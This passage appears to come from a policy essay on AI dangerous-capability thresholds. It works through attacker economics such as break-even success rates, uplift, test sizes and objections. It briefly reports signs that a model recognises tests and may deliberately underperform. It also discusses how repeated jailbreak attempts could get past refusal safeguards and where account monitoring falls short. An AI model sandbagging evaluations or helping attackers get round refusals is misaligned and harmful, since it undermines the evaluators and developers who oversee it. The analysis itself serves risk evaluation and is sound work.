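A threshold written for a particular kind of attacker would combine the two approaches. The developer would use a risk calculation to choose a success rate, then test whether the model reaches it. The uncertain estimates would be used to set the threshold, so people could debate them before the test, and the test itself would still measure ability.

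### Setting a threshold for one attacker

The work has five steps:

1. Choose an attacker and a goal, such as a criminal who wants to extort money from small companies.
2. Estimate the attacker's budget, the number of suitable targets, the payoff from a success, the chance and cost of exposure, and how easily the attacker can tell whether an attempt worked.
3. Calculate the success rate that would be enough for this attacker.
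4. Lower that rate to allow for better tools and falling prices.
5. Design a test large and realistic enough to detect the lowered rate.

For example, suppose the criminal has 10,000 possible targets and a model that costs $10 a run. Finding each target and checking the result costs another $15, so each attempt costs $25. A success brings in $3,000 after laundering and other costs, so the break-even success rate is $25 ÷ $3,000, or 0.83%.

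A model with a 1% success rate is just above the break-even rate. Attacking all 10,000 targets would cost $250,000 and produce about 100 successes worth $300,000, for a profit of $50,000. With this many targets, luck matters little, and the criminal has only about a 5% chance of losing money.

But small errors in the inputs can reverse the result. If the test included only targets with a usable flaw, and half of the actual targets have none, the real success rate is 0.5% and the criminal loses about $100,000. If checking each attempt takes another $20 of work, the break-even rate rises to 1.5%.

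The threshold should also reflect uplift. Suppose the same criminal could hire a person who succeeds in 5% of attempts, at $400 per attempt. Each success would cost $8,000 on average and bring in $3,000, so nobody would attempt the attack. A model with a fifth of that person's success rate makes the attack profitable. An evaluator who compared only success rates would conclude that the model was no help.

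Such a threshold might read: "The model succeeds often enough for a criminal to profit from attacking 10,000 ordinary small companies, which at today's prices means at least 0.83% of attempts." This is longer than the developers' wording, but an evaluator could test it and a critic could dispute each number.

### One result, four attackers

The next table shows the same calculation for four attackers, all using a model that succeeds in 1% of runs and costs $10 a run. The other inputs are illustrative.

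| Attacker | Inputs | What a 1% rate gives | Rate that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-net criminal | 10,000 targets, $25 per attempt, $3,000 per success | About 100 successes and $50,000 profit | 0.83% to break even |
| Gang with one target | $500, $10 per attempt | 39% chance of success | 1.4% for an even chance |
| State operator who must stay unseen | One target, 5% chance of exposure after each failure | 17% chance of success before exposure | 31% for a 90% chance |
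| Group with one try | A success would kill 1,000 people | 1% chance of success, or 10 expected deaths | 0.1% for one expected death |

The same result is above the threshold for the criminal and the group with one try, and below it for the gang and the state operator.

The gang's chance is 39% only if its 50 attempts are independent and it pays only for the runs. If it also had the criminal's other costs of $15 per attempt, its $500 would pay for 20 attempts and its chance would fall to 18%.

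The last column depends on what the attacker wants in the first three rows, but on what everyone else will tolerate in the last row, because a group willing to act on a 1% chance has no minimum success rate. The limit of one expected death per group is arbitrary, and a government would have to choose its own. It would also have to consider how many such groups exist and what they could do without AI. If the group already had a 0.4% chance without AI, AI would account for six of the ten expected deaths.

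### From the threshold to the test

Suppose that, within the period a release decision has to cover, better tools double the model's success rate and the price of a run falls from $10 to $1. The criminal's total cost per attempt falls to $16, which lowers the break-even rate to 0.53%. Since better tools would double the model's current rate, a rate of 0.27% in today's test would be enough for the criminal to break even by then. The table shows the same adjustment for all four attackers and how many runs would have to fail before an evaluator could rule out the lowered rate with 95% confidence.

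| Attacker | Rate before the margin | Rate after the margin | Failed runs needed | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-net criminal | 0.83% | 0.27% | About 1,100 | $11,000 |
| Gang with one target | 1.4% | 0.07% | About 4,300 | $43,000 |
| State operator | 31% | 16% | 18 | $180 |
| Group with one try | 0.1% | 0.05% | About 6,000 | $60,000 |

Cheaper runs matter most to the gang, because $500 would now buy 500 attempts. The gang's threshold falls twentyfold, and the model with a 1% success rate goes from below it to far above it. The state operator and the group with one try gain nothing from lower prices, because money doesn't limit them.

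A factor of two for better tools may be too small, since AISI's example of a larger token budget implies a factor of six. OpenAI's framework reduces this problem by having evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because tools will keep improving after the test.

The four attackers also need different tests:

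- **For the criminal**, evaluators need many varied tasks, including systems with no usable flaw.
- **For the gang**, they need many runs on each task.
- **For the state operator**, they need active defenders, without whom the chance of exposure is a guess. Eighteen runs may be enough to rule out a 16% success rate, but not to measure how often failures raise an alarm.
- **For the group with one try**, they need to cover the whole project. A safe test can do this only in part, so experts have to estimate the rest.

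Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. A criminal who scans the internet begins outside, while a gang that has bought stolen access begins inside, so a single combined success rate would misstate the chances of at least one of them.

All these run counts are based on the assumption that the model doesn't deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of recognising tests in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

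### Arguments against separate thresholds

Critics can object that evaluators know too little about attackers. Nobody has reliable figures for criminals' budgets, and the payoff from a success can vary widely. If the payoff is anywhere from $1,000 to $10,000, the criminal's break-even success rate ranges from 2.5% down to 0.25%, and a test result of 1% could be above or below it.

This is a serious limitation, but thresholds without numbers have it too. Deciding that a model gives "significant" help also requires assumptions about who will use it and what they will gain. Writing the assumptions down shows which ones matter. For example, the price of a run is irrelevant for the group with one try, so nobody needs to estimate it.

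When the data are inconclusive, evaluators can use the more cautious value. OpenAI already does something similar. In August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and concluded in September that the model was Critical.

Another objection is that more numbers give a developer more to dispute. A company whose model succeeds in 1% of runs could argue that criminals earn $2,000 per success instead of $3,000. That would raise the break-even rate to 1.25%, putting the model below the threshold. A company under pressure to release could probably find an expert to support the $2,000 estimate.

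The best protection is to fix the inputs before testing and have someone outside the company review them. Anthropic took a step in this direction in April 2026, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, the documents in which Anthropic assesses its models' risks. Haggling also happens when thresholds are worded vaguely, but it leaves no record, whereas a change from $3,000 to $2,000 is at least visible and the company would have to defend it.

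However, the thresholds should cover only a few kinds of attacker, such as four, so that a reader can check every assumption. A developer could hide a convenient assumption in a list of forty.

The strongest argument for fixed capability thresholds is that developers can plan around them. Safeguards take months to build, and a developer can start work when a model seems likely to manage a certain kind of attack. A threshold that moves with the price of computing or the latest ransom payments is harder to prepare for. An unchanged model could even cross it after release.

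But that last possibility is part of the risk. A model that was too expensive for criminals in January may be affordable in December, and a fixed threshold wouldn't reflect the change. The safeguards required at a fixed threshold can also change. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

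Developers could combine the two approaches by keeping their current levels, which determine what safeguards a model needs, and using attacker-specific success rates to decide when a test result reaches a level. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are the obvious place for such rates. The levels would stay the same, and only the test scores required to reach them would need regular updates.

For a simple decision about whether to release a model to everyone without safeguards, evaluators can set the threshold by the attacker who needs the lowest success rate. If a group with one try makes a 0.1% success rate unacceptable, there seems to be little point in calculating that a state operator needs 31%. Evaluators could save money by testing only for the lowest rate.

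That attacker isn't the same for every ability. A model that is good at breaking into shopping websites is of little use to a group seeking mass casualties, so the criminal's 0.83% would be the rate that matters. A margin can also change which attacker needs the lower rate. In the example, the gang needs a higher rate than the criminal at today's prices, but a much lower one after the price of a run falls.

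Different attackers also call for different safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get past Astra's refusals. That would hardly slow down a patient criminal who could keep trying unnoticed, so OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter refusals to users it considers higher-risk. Monitoring works best against attackers who need thousands of runs, but a group that needs only one good answer may never attract attention. To stop such a group, the model has to refuse reliably, or the developer has to restrict the ability to people it has vetted.
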